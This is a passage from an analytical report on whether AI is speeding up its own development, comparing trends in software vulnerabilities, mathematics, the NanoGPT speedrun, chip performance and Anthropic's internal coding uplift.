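The flaws credited to AI account for only part of the rise. Without them, cURL's count would still be growing at almost five times the 2025 pace. Some finders probably used AI without saying so, and others may have searched harder because they feared that attackers would use it. The credits are also imprecise, because for 14 of the 15 cURL flaws, the only evidence of AI use is that the finder worked for an AI security company.

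cURL had two flaws above the lowest severity rating in 2025 and 14 in less than half of 2026, so the extra flaws were not all trivial. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number published rose 45%. Exploitation can come months or years after discovery, so this gap may narrow.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, almost doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped to solve three problems from several established lists of open problems in 2026.

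METR found no clear acceleration in seven series on algorithms.

| Series | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT, training a small language model | Regular records since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier | Latest accepted record cut the time by 23% | That record |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year | One 0.6% speedup |
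| Gurobi, optimisation software | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize for compressing text | No record since October 2023 | None |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent, a theoretical limit on speed | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

These seven flat lines are weaker evidence against AI feedback than they may appear, because AI made a visible contribution to only two of them, NanoGPT and CIFAR-10. Only those two test whether AI speeds up this kind of work. The other five are closer to controls, and they suggest that nothing else, such as cheaper computing, was speeding up algorithm research in general.

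Several of the series could not have shown an acceleration by August. Gurobi's figures are annual and stopped in 2025, before the trial break date. The matrix-multiplication record improved about once every two years after 2010. If AI had tripled that rate in January, the chance of no new record by mid-August would still have been about 45%.

### Mathematics since August

METR's cautious judgement on mathematics is now out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

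AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides a separate estimate of the normal rate, based on conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. It estimates that half of notable conjectures are resolved within about 100 years. At that rate, about 0.35 of 100 open problems would be resolved in six months, so the recent pace was roughly 90 times normal. The two lists differ, and both depend on which problems people remember, but the change is too large for this to matter much. It is also far too large for extra funding or publicity to explain without AI, so the lack of a good control matters less here than in most fields.

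Much of the wave came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A computer-checked proof accompanied 42%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

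The release also shows why the number of solved problems can't by itself measure how fast a field's methods are improving. All 372 results share roughly one publication date, although the model must have found them over a longer period. The total also depends on how many problems OpenAI chose to attempt. The same model might have solved twice as many if OpenAI had given it 8,000 similar problems. The success rate on a fixed set of problems would be a better measure, if each attempt had the same budget.

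Budgets were fairly small. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost the same as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Counterexamples, which might be easier for a computer to find, made up only 21% of OpenAI's release. djbinder found that they were slightly less common among AI's results than among people's results from the past decade.

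Deciding how much credit AI deserves is harder when it works with people. Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if AI clearly contributed the core ideas. Epoch refused to count one solution because the people who wrote it could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. This strict rule reduces the count but makes it easier to interpret. To measure the pace of a whole field, though, it is better to count every solution, whoever found it, and look for a change in the total.

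Some of the new mathematics concerns algorithms. In October, OpenAI published a way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, in slightly fewer than the *n* log *n* steps that the usual method needs for *n* values. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the new method reduces the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a million values, that saves less than one part in a trillion, even if the new method has no extra overhead, and Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it in practice soon. In November, OpenAI reduced the number of steps to about *n* √(log *n*) in a standard theoretical model, which is a much larger theoretical gain.

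These are major theoretical results, but they don't make AI training faster yet. The Fourier transform also wasn't one of METR's seven series. Adding it now because it improved, while leaving out other algorithms that didn't, would bias the comparison towards finding an acceleration.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public data on AI research come from the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors try to train a language model of 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The chips and the data stay the same, so larger training budgets and better text can't lower the time. Every record includes its code, so researchers can check what changed.

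GPT-2's training time has fallen 700-fold since 2019, but only part of that reduction came from this competition. According to METR, the speedrun cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a factor of 31. The remaining factor of about 23 came earlier. Training therefore sped up about 1.8-fold a year before the competition and 6.5-fold a year during it. This apparent acceleration happened while the competition was catching up with the rest of the field. Almost all of the first 20 records applied or adapted ideas that researchers had already developed elsewhere.

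Other estimates of progress since 2019 differ because they measure different things. Karpathy, as quoted by Willison (2026), calculates that the cost of training to GPT-2's level fell from $43,000 to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten of the total drop, which leaves about 1.8-fold a year for everything else. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work, counts only reductions in the number of calculations, with data and model size held fixed, and gets 1.6-fold a year.

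The pace also varied widely around the average. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a stall in the first half of 2025, followed by a rapid recovery. The latest time in the table comes from a post that Backlist collected in June 2026 about an AI-made record.

| Period | Best time | Time needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 3 minutes | 2 months |
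| January to July 2025 | About 3 minutes | Almost no progress |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 3 to 1.43 minutes | 7.5 months |
| March to June 2026 | 1.43 to 1.29 minutes | About 20 months |

Progress in late 2025 looks like an acceleration compared with the stall, but like a slowdown compared with 2024. METR thinks people may have used AI in late 2025 without reporting it, which could explain part of the recovery. But if AI were the main influence on the pace, progress should have been faster in spring 2026, when agents were much better. However, three months is a short period, and further gains may be harder as fixed overhead, such as loading data, takes up more of the remaining time. Even so, the data show no sign of a lasting acceleration.

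#### What AI has contributed

By March 2026, the competition had credited AI systems with four records, each shared with a person. Systems called Hiverge and Locus sped up training by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Aster improved how the program reads memory. Station changed the training schedule and found a bug, missed by people for months, that made the program ignore one of its settings. A larger record came in June from a company called Recursive, which cut the time by 3%.

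Some human contributions were much more important. Muon, a new way of updating a model's parameters during training, cut the training time by 21% in October 2024, and developers have since used it in very large models such as Kimi K2. METR classified none of the first four AI records as deep. But most recent human records weren't deep either, so four examples can't show that AI has worse ideas than people. The competition also doesn't record failed attempts or how much computing power the AI systems used.

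METR's test of AI agents, mentioned earlier, fills part of that gap. After interviewing two of the most successful competitors, METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. With budgets of up to $10,000 each, the best two agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speedups of about 1.5% and 1%. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas but thought most amounted to adjusting settings.

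METR estimated that, surprisingly, each 1% gain took about the same amount of human labour throughout the drop in training time from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the economists' model, this means that β is near zero, so ideas were not getting harder to find. If that were true of AI research in general, even weak AI feedback would be self-sustaining. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range, and its labour figures depend on a few people's memories and an AI system's guesses.

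Newer agents seem better, though the comparison is less clean. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents worked on a version of the competition that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. They lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the chips alone would cost about $42,000.

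People then retook the lead with a record of 2,600 steps. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, agents started from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Fable 5 may have benefited from seeing relevant solutions in its training data, a problem METR found when it started agents from an old NanoGPT record. Even so, the difference between the models is large enough to suggest that what agents can achieve is growing quickly.

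### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why agents might set records without changing the long-run trend. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, given enough time. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low ones, so running it again after it has picked those yields no further improvements.

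Let *s* be the share of apples within the agent's reach, and let *h* and *a* measure how much searching people and agents have done. If searching finds apples at random, the share left on the tree is

share remaining = s × e^(−h − a) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

Searching by people reduces both terms, but searching by the agent reduces only the first, so the share remaining can't fall below (1 − s) × e^(−h) however much the agent searches.

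Suppose people alone would halve the remaining apples each year, and a new agent can reach 30% of them. If the agent quickly picks all of those, it adds about six months of human progress. People then continue at their old pace. A better agent released a year later might reach 50% of the original apples. It would pick 29% of those left on the tree, which adds almost another six months. As long as each year's agent adds about this much, progress is about 1.5 times as fast as before, and a chart with few data points would show a steeper line instead of separate jumps.

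If AI multiplies researchers' productivity, as is usually assumed, progress should stay fast during a long gap between new AI models, whereas under apple-picking it should return to its earlier pace. Frequent releases currently make the two hard to distinguish. Reality is probably a mixture, because researchers also use AI to help with their own ideas, and a deep human discovery can create new easy improvements for agents to find.

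The quick gains and early plateau in METR's NanoGPT tests fit the model well, but they don't prove it. METR ran only six agents, and the agents used much of their budget on inefficient experiments.

Mathematics shows that the level at which today's agents get stuck may be a poor guide to where next year's will. By spring 2026, AI had helped to solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, and around six hundred remained unsolved. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI was solving the easiest ones, and expected a later model to solve "a few more". The autumn wave of results did come with better models, as he expected, but it reached some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

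Apple-picking could also become self-sustaining, but only if each generation of agents finds enough improvements to raise the next generation's reach by more than its own rose. This depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect fewer easy gains in pretraining than in areas such as writing better prompts, because testing is so expensive in pretraining.

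### Why some fields accelerated and others did not

Spending explains part of the difference. In April 2026, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of Claude Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The two NanoGPT competitors whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. But the progress of METR's agents levelled off well before they had spent $10,000, so spending more on the same agents would probably not have changed the NanoGPT trend much.

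How easily an agent can check its work also matters. An agent can confirm many vulnerabilities by making the program fail, and a computer can check a formal proof. Limited chances to test code may also be why WeirdML scores did not accelerate. But a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so slow checking can't be the main reason NanoGPT progress did not accelerate. Random variation between runs does make small gains hard to confirm, however. When METR re-ran promising solutions at least 40 times, the apparent gains of its two weakest agents disappeared.

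The number of separate targets seems more important. OpenAI's model failed on about nine problems in ten and still produced hundreds of results, because each problem was a separate chance to succeed. Even a single program such as cURL has many places where there could be a flaw. NanoGPT, by contrast, is one short program that experts have already improved 82 times, and every new gain has to work with all the earlier ones. If this explanation is right, agents should make faster progress on parts of AI development that few people have tried to optimise. A large AI company probably has many of these.

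Poor data explains why some trends show no acceleration, especially those with at most one data point a year. It doesn't explain why Stockfish shows none, since its progress is measured frequently and on fixed hardware. But AI is credited with only one small speedup to Stockfish, so the steady pace may just mean that few people have seriously tried using AI to improve it.

Secrecy is the most important explanation for anyone measuring how much AI speeds up its own development. AI companies have good reasons to hide better training methods, but they occasionally reveal a gain. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. OpenAI says work by GPT-5.6 Sol made the company's models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version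 of Fable 5 will help develop advanced AI, so competitors may be working with weaker tools than Anthropic's own researchers.

Secrecy could therefore hide an acceleration in AI research, but it can't explain why public projects such as Stockfish haven't sped up. To test whether secrecy or the agents' weakness at optimisation better explains the flat public trends, METR or another outside group could give the strongest available agents the same large budget on several public programs, including some that people have barely optimised. If the agents quickly improved the neglected programs but not NanoGPT, similar gains would probably be available inside AI companies. If they made little progress on any of the programs, secrecy would be a less convincing explanation.

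## Chip and computing-capacity trends

AI can rewrite a program in hours, but a better chip takes a year or more to get from the first design to a data centre. If AI is speeding up its own development, hardware trends should therefore be among the last to steepen. No hardware trend yet shows an acceleration that AI is likely to have caused, and a convincing one is very unlikely to appear before 2029.

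### What the hardware series measure

Epoch AI publishes most of the public data, including the specifications of more than 180 AI chips. Operations per second for each chip, watt or dollar could show whether AI is helping engineers design better chips, and the time between chip generations could show whether it is helping them finish sooner. Total installed capacity shows much less about either, because it also depends on how many chips companies buy.

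The table's per-chip figure comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, and its per-watt figure comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The other figures are Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, some of them from its *Trends in AI* dashboard.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main causes other than AI |
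|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second per chip | 36% | 2.3 years | New manufacturing processes, larger chips |
| Energy efficiency | 40% | 2.1 years | New processes, lower-precision arithmetic |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years | New chip generations, whose performance has risen faster than their prices |
| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Spending |
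| Total installed capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Spending |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months | Spending concentrated on one site |

### Whether any of the trends has bent

Performance per dollar shows the sharpest change in growth rate. Epoch AI found that it grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. The doubling time nominally fell from 12 years to about one.

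The bend came when buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper chips to its Blackwell chips. Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips in late 2024, so its engineers must have designed them before coding agents were much use. Over a longer period the pace looks ordinary. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100, an improvement of 49% a year, which is the same as the recent trend. Chip performance improves in steps, so an analyst needs data from several generations to see a change of slope.

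The time between Nvidia's chip generations hasn't clearly shortened either. In Epoch AI's sales data, the first Hopper chips appear in the third quarter of 2022 and the first Blackwell chips nine quarters later. Nvidia has recently begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026. The gap between Blackwell and Rubin will therefore be at least seven quarters, and a single slightly shorter gap would be weak evidence that new generations are arriving faster.

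Growth in computing capacity has slowed. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

Slower growth in chip sales eventually slows growth in total AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and nobody retires old chips, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold, with a doubling time of 8.5 months. The usual estimate of a seven-month doubling time is an average since 2022 and already looks slightly too short.

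The largest sites are an exception. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, the two series define a site differently, and a company can build a larger site just by putting more of its budget in one place.

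Changing the unit of measurement can also make growth appear to accelerate. Epoch AI measures capacity by how many 8-bit operations chips can perform per second. Its researcher Jason Li also measured how much work the chips could do running AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who switched from the 8-bit measure to the agent measure would see growth speed up by about 60% on a logarithmic scale.

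### Faster code on existing chips

AI can help soonest with kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Engineers can test a new kernel in minutes and may be able to use it within weeks.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known case. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It sped up one kernel by 23%, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. No speedup of that kernel could have saved more than that 5%. AlphaEvolve also cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

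More recent agents can beat experts on some of the most heavily optimised kernels. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 spent seven days optimising kernels for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. The agent explored more than 500 approaches on a Blackwell chip. Its best kernel was up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source version, though in some settings the difference was within measurement noise.

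Gains are much larger where people have optimised less. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.2 to 17 times in production, though over standard PyTorch code rather than hand-tuned kernels. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These results fit the idea that agents struggle with the NanoGPT speedrun because experts have already improved that program many times.

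Speeding up individual kernels doesn't always speed up the whole system. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five agents rewrite kernels that companies use in production, and then put the new kernels back into 11 complete models. Four of the agents made isolated kernels 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast on average. In complete models, the best average speedup was 1.25 times, and only 22 of 110 sets of kernels worked without changes. The largest gains came in models for tasks such as detecting objects and predicting protein structures. The speed of serving language models stayed within 6% of the production version.

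Expert knowledge still seems to matter for writing GPU kernels. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of the hardware's theoretical limit on tasks taken from real use, mostly because they lacked specialist knowledge rather than coding ability. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), Shui, Ma and colleagues found that agents with expert guidance wrote faster kernels than agents working alone.

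None of this work can change the chip trends in the table, which are based on the peak performance listed on each chip's specification sheet. A better kernel brings real performance closer to that peak, so it counts as algorithmic efficiency or as a lower cost of running models. Chip data alone would therefore not show AI's fastest contribution to computing.

### How little these gains shift an annual trend

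The next table shows, for several gains, how long chips would normally take to improve as much in performance per dollar. The scheduling gain also comes from AlphaEvolve, which found a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines.

| Improvement | Gain for the whole system | Equivalent chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | 0.7% | 6 days |
| Gemini training kernel | 1% | 9 days |
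| Serving language models, upper limit in Oliaro and colleagues' test | 6% | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's text generation, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | 4 months |
| Best agent's average across all kinds of model in the same test by Oliaro and colleagues | 25% | 7 months |

Each of these gains happens only once, so AI has to keep finding new ones to change the slope. One new 1% gain every year would raise annual growth from 49% to 50.5% and shorten the doubling time from 20.9 months to 20.3. That change would be too small to detect, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 36% to 66%. Halving the doubling time would take about 40 new 1% gains every year.

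Kernel improvements belong under algorithmic efficiency, where their effect looks even smaller. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress.

### Circuit design and verification

AI can also help design chips, but the benefits arrive one or more design cycles later. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future version of Google's AI chip, the TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, engineers were regularly using the system to design TPUs and had built one of its circuits into the next generation. The company hasn't published how much faster or smaller the chip became, so these reports don't show whether AI is speeding up chip progress.

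OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had taken nine months to bring their Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send the design to the factory. Advanced chips typically take 18 to 24 months, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*.

AI probably accounts for little of the difference. OpenAI credits its models with speeding up only parts of the work. It also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between software and hardware engineers. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which Greg Brockman said the models searched for better settings for components that engineers had already optimised. This made the components considerably smaller and saved weeks. Even a whole month would be only a ninth of the nine months saved compared with an 18-month project. Tom's Hardware also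 says it is unclear how much the companies used AI.

Smaller components make room for more computing power on a chip, but the effect on the whole chip is modest. If AI shrank the arithmetic circuits by 10% and they covered 30% of the chip, that would free 3% of the area. Even if engineers could turn all of that area into extra performance, the gain would equal about four weeks of normal progress in performance per dollar.

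Other chip designers may also be getting less help from AI than the AI companies get, because Anthropic's restrictions on the public version of Claude Fable 5 cover chip design too, as METR points out.

### Factories and data centres

At the manufacturing stage, the delays grow to years. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. This lets its engineers run larger simulations, but they still have to turn the results into a working process before a factory can mass-produce chips with it. Developing a new process or building a factory usually takes several years. Even after the chips exist, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

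These delays also limit how quickly feedback through hardware could grow. In Burtsev's model with R at 1.5, a small lead takes at least 10 months to double if each trip around the loop takes half a year, and at least five years if each trip takes three years.

### Why installed capacity is a poor signature

Installed capacity mostly reflects what companies spend. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $39 billion of inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Yearly spending rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about two thirds of the growth in computing power sold.

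Cloud companies' capital spending may soon reach a limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. If lenders became more cautious, computing capacity would grow more slowly, even if AI made chip designers much more productive.

Supply problems have a similar effect. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips so scarce that phones and computers became more expensive. A better processor design adds little to total computing capacity if there isn't enough memory to go with it.

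The shortage can also distort performance per dollar. Suppose memory makes up 30% of a chip's price and then doubles in cost. If the manufacturer passes this on, the price rises by 30%, which cancels about eight months of normal improvement. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and uses one fixed price for most chips, so it misses most of this effect.

AI feedback could even lower performance per dollar for a while, if Todd is right that better algorithms make scarce chips worth more.

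### Separating better design from other improvements

The best measure for detecting AI's help with chip design is performance per square millimetre of silicon, compared across chips with the same manufacturing process, arithmetic precision and power use. A change in any of those three factors can raise performance without any improvement in design.

New manufacturing processes fit more transistors into the same area. Comparing chips made with similar processes removes most of that effect, but the chips can still differ in how much silicon they use. Nvidia makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on versions of the same process, but a Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Much of its advantage over a Hopper chip comes from this extra silicon, and would appear as progress in a per-chip series.

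A chip can do more operations per second at lower precision, which uses fewer bits for each number. A chip that can perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second might perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's price series corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits, which gives the same result in both cases. Without this correction, the series could rise unusually fast for years while developers switched formats, because Epoch AI found that new number formats have taken three to four years to spread.

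Prices need a correction too. A dollar spent on Hopper chips bought 25% more performance in late 2025 than in early 2023. Epoch AI used the same specifications throughout, so the gain came from a fall in the chips' price, which inflation reduced further in real terms. Suppliers' margins distort the figures even more. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays to have them made, but Nvidia's at what customers pay. If buyers had moved a tenth of their spending in late 2025 from Nvidia's GB300 to Google's TPU v6e, average performance per dollar would have risen by about 15% without any new technology.

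According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in semiconductors requires growing research effort. AI could supply some of that effort, so even a perfectly corrected series could stay straight while AI contributed.

### What would be convincing, and when

The most convincing pattern would be a faster rise in chip performance, with manufacturing process, numerical precision and power held fixed, over at least two chip generations and at several companies. The companies that used AI most heavily would improve most, without an unusual increase in their engineering staff. Their records would also show that AI produced the circuits responsible for the gains.

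Two new generations might be enough to detect a large speedup. Suppose a generation arrives every two years and typically lies about 20% above or below the trend, and the analyst already knows the old slope and the scatter. If the pace doubled from 49% a year, the change would be 2.8 standard errors after two new generations. A 30% speedup would be 0.8 standard errors after two generations and 1.7 after three.

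The dates depend on when AI became useful for most of a chip's design. If that happened in mid-2026, a project as fast as Jalapeño would reach tape-out in spring 2027. OpenAI had working samples of Jalapeño in June 2026 and planned to start deploying it at the end of the year, six months later. If the new chip took a few months to go from tape-out to samples and another six to deployment, it would reach data centres around the start of 2028. A second generation on the same schedule could follow around the end of 2028, and analysts would then need time to test it. On a typical schedule of 18 to 24 months, the second generation would not arrive until about 2030 or 2031.

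Design times could provide earlier evidence. If several companies reached tape-out in nine months during 2027 without simplifying their chips or hiring far more engineers, AI would be a much better explanation for the short design times than it is for Jalapeño's alone.

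## Measurements inside AI companies that could establish the cause

Chip trends will reveal little about AI's effect on its own development before 2029, but AI companies could measure that effect now. They know what their AI systems work on, how much compute those systems use, and which discoveries went into each new model. The figures they have published show large gains in coding, but these lead to much smaller gains in overall AI progress.

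### What outsiders cannot observe

Outsiders can measure capability and roughly estimate algorithmic efficiency, but they can't see how much of the research effort came from AI. More trend data wouldn't help, because hiring and AI assistance can have the same effect on the trend.

To establish the cause, we still need to know how much research effort rises when a company's AI gets better. Companies could measure this through uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a researcher's or team's output. Most of their published figures measure something slightly different, such as code written or time saved.

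### Code written at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as they had before 2025. The amount merged per person had been flat for the company's first four years, so there was no earlier growth to subtract. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, the amount reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. The cause is unusually clear because Claude wrote most of the new code.

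But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold growth almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure is also an average, so a few people running many agents could raise it while the median engineer gained much less.

Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research, because the company would never have spent four years on them.

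Tests of code quality can mislead too. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but another copy of Claude judged success. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. Counting only merged code avoids part of this problem if reviewers still check it carefully.

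### From code to research progress

Kwa argues that eight times as much code implies that AI coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's individual researchers. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments, because researchers would change how they spend their time.

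| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very easily (3) | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, researchers write code so quickly that they can spend most of their time on other things. In the last row, AI speeds up coding much less, but researchers spend almost all their time on it. Either way, they produce eight times as much code and about 2.8 times as much research.

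The result depends much more on how researchers spent their time before AI. Kwa assumed a share of one half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. If the true share was a third, uplift would be exactly 2, and if it was smaller, uplift would be lower.

AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and uplift to about 2. But Kwa argues that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output had risen only 2.5-fold, so wordiness can't explain most of the later growth.

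This reply is weaker against the objection that much of the new code is barely useful. As code gets easier to produce, people ask for more things they don't really need. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have had AI redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Another METR researcher, Nate Rush, suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa still thinks uplift of about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate.

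Research also needs compute for experiments, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which research speed is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. Overall progress also depends on training compute. The next table shows the effect of the eightfold rise at each of these steps.

| | Kwa's simple case | Allowing for wordier code | Rush's objection |
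|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8× | 8× | 8× |
| Equivalent useful code | 8× | 4.4× | 2.5× |
| Output per researcher | 2.8× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| Speed of algorithmic research | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |

The last row assumes that, without AI's help, algorithmic efficiency would triple each year while training compute quadrupled. The row shows only the initial effect, before researchers reach harder ideas. Under these assumptions, doubling the overall pace would require an uplift of about 8.6, close to Cotra's estimate of around ten.

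In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI's effect on its overall pace was still "well short of" a sustained doubling, which fits every column of the table. Cotra reports that by November, the company had stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To justify that change, code output must have kept growing very quickly, AI must be helping with more than code, or something else must be contributing.

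### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys could measure how much AI helps with all kinds of work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude unnecessary extra work. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

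Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, without getting tired. Under the assumptions in the table, this would speed up algorithmic research only 2.1-fold and overall progress 1.5-fold.

Outside Anthropic, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people can save a lot of time on tasks that don't matter much. If Anthropic's employees were thinking about speed when they reported a fourfold gain, the same ratio would imply that the value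 of their work rose only 1.9 to 2.7 times.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew developers in the 2025 experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points.

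That experiment compared tasks done with and without AI, which is a much better method than asking people to guess. But it is getting harder to run, because working without AI now takes so much longer. As an easier alternative, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the implied time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures are best read as upper limits on uplift, because the records leave out work done without the AI agent and include tasks that people would never have done by hand.

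### Choosing what to try next

If AI only wrote code, shortages of good ideas and of compute for experiments would soon limit its contribution. Better research judgement would help with both, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

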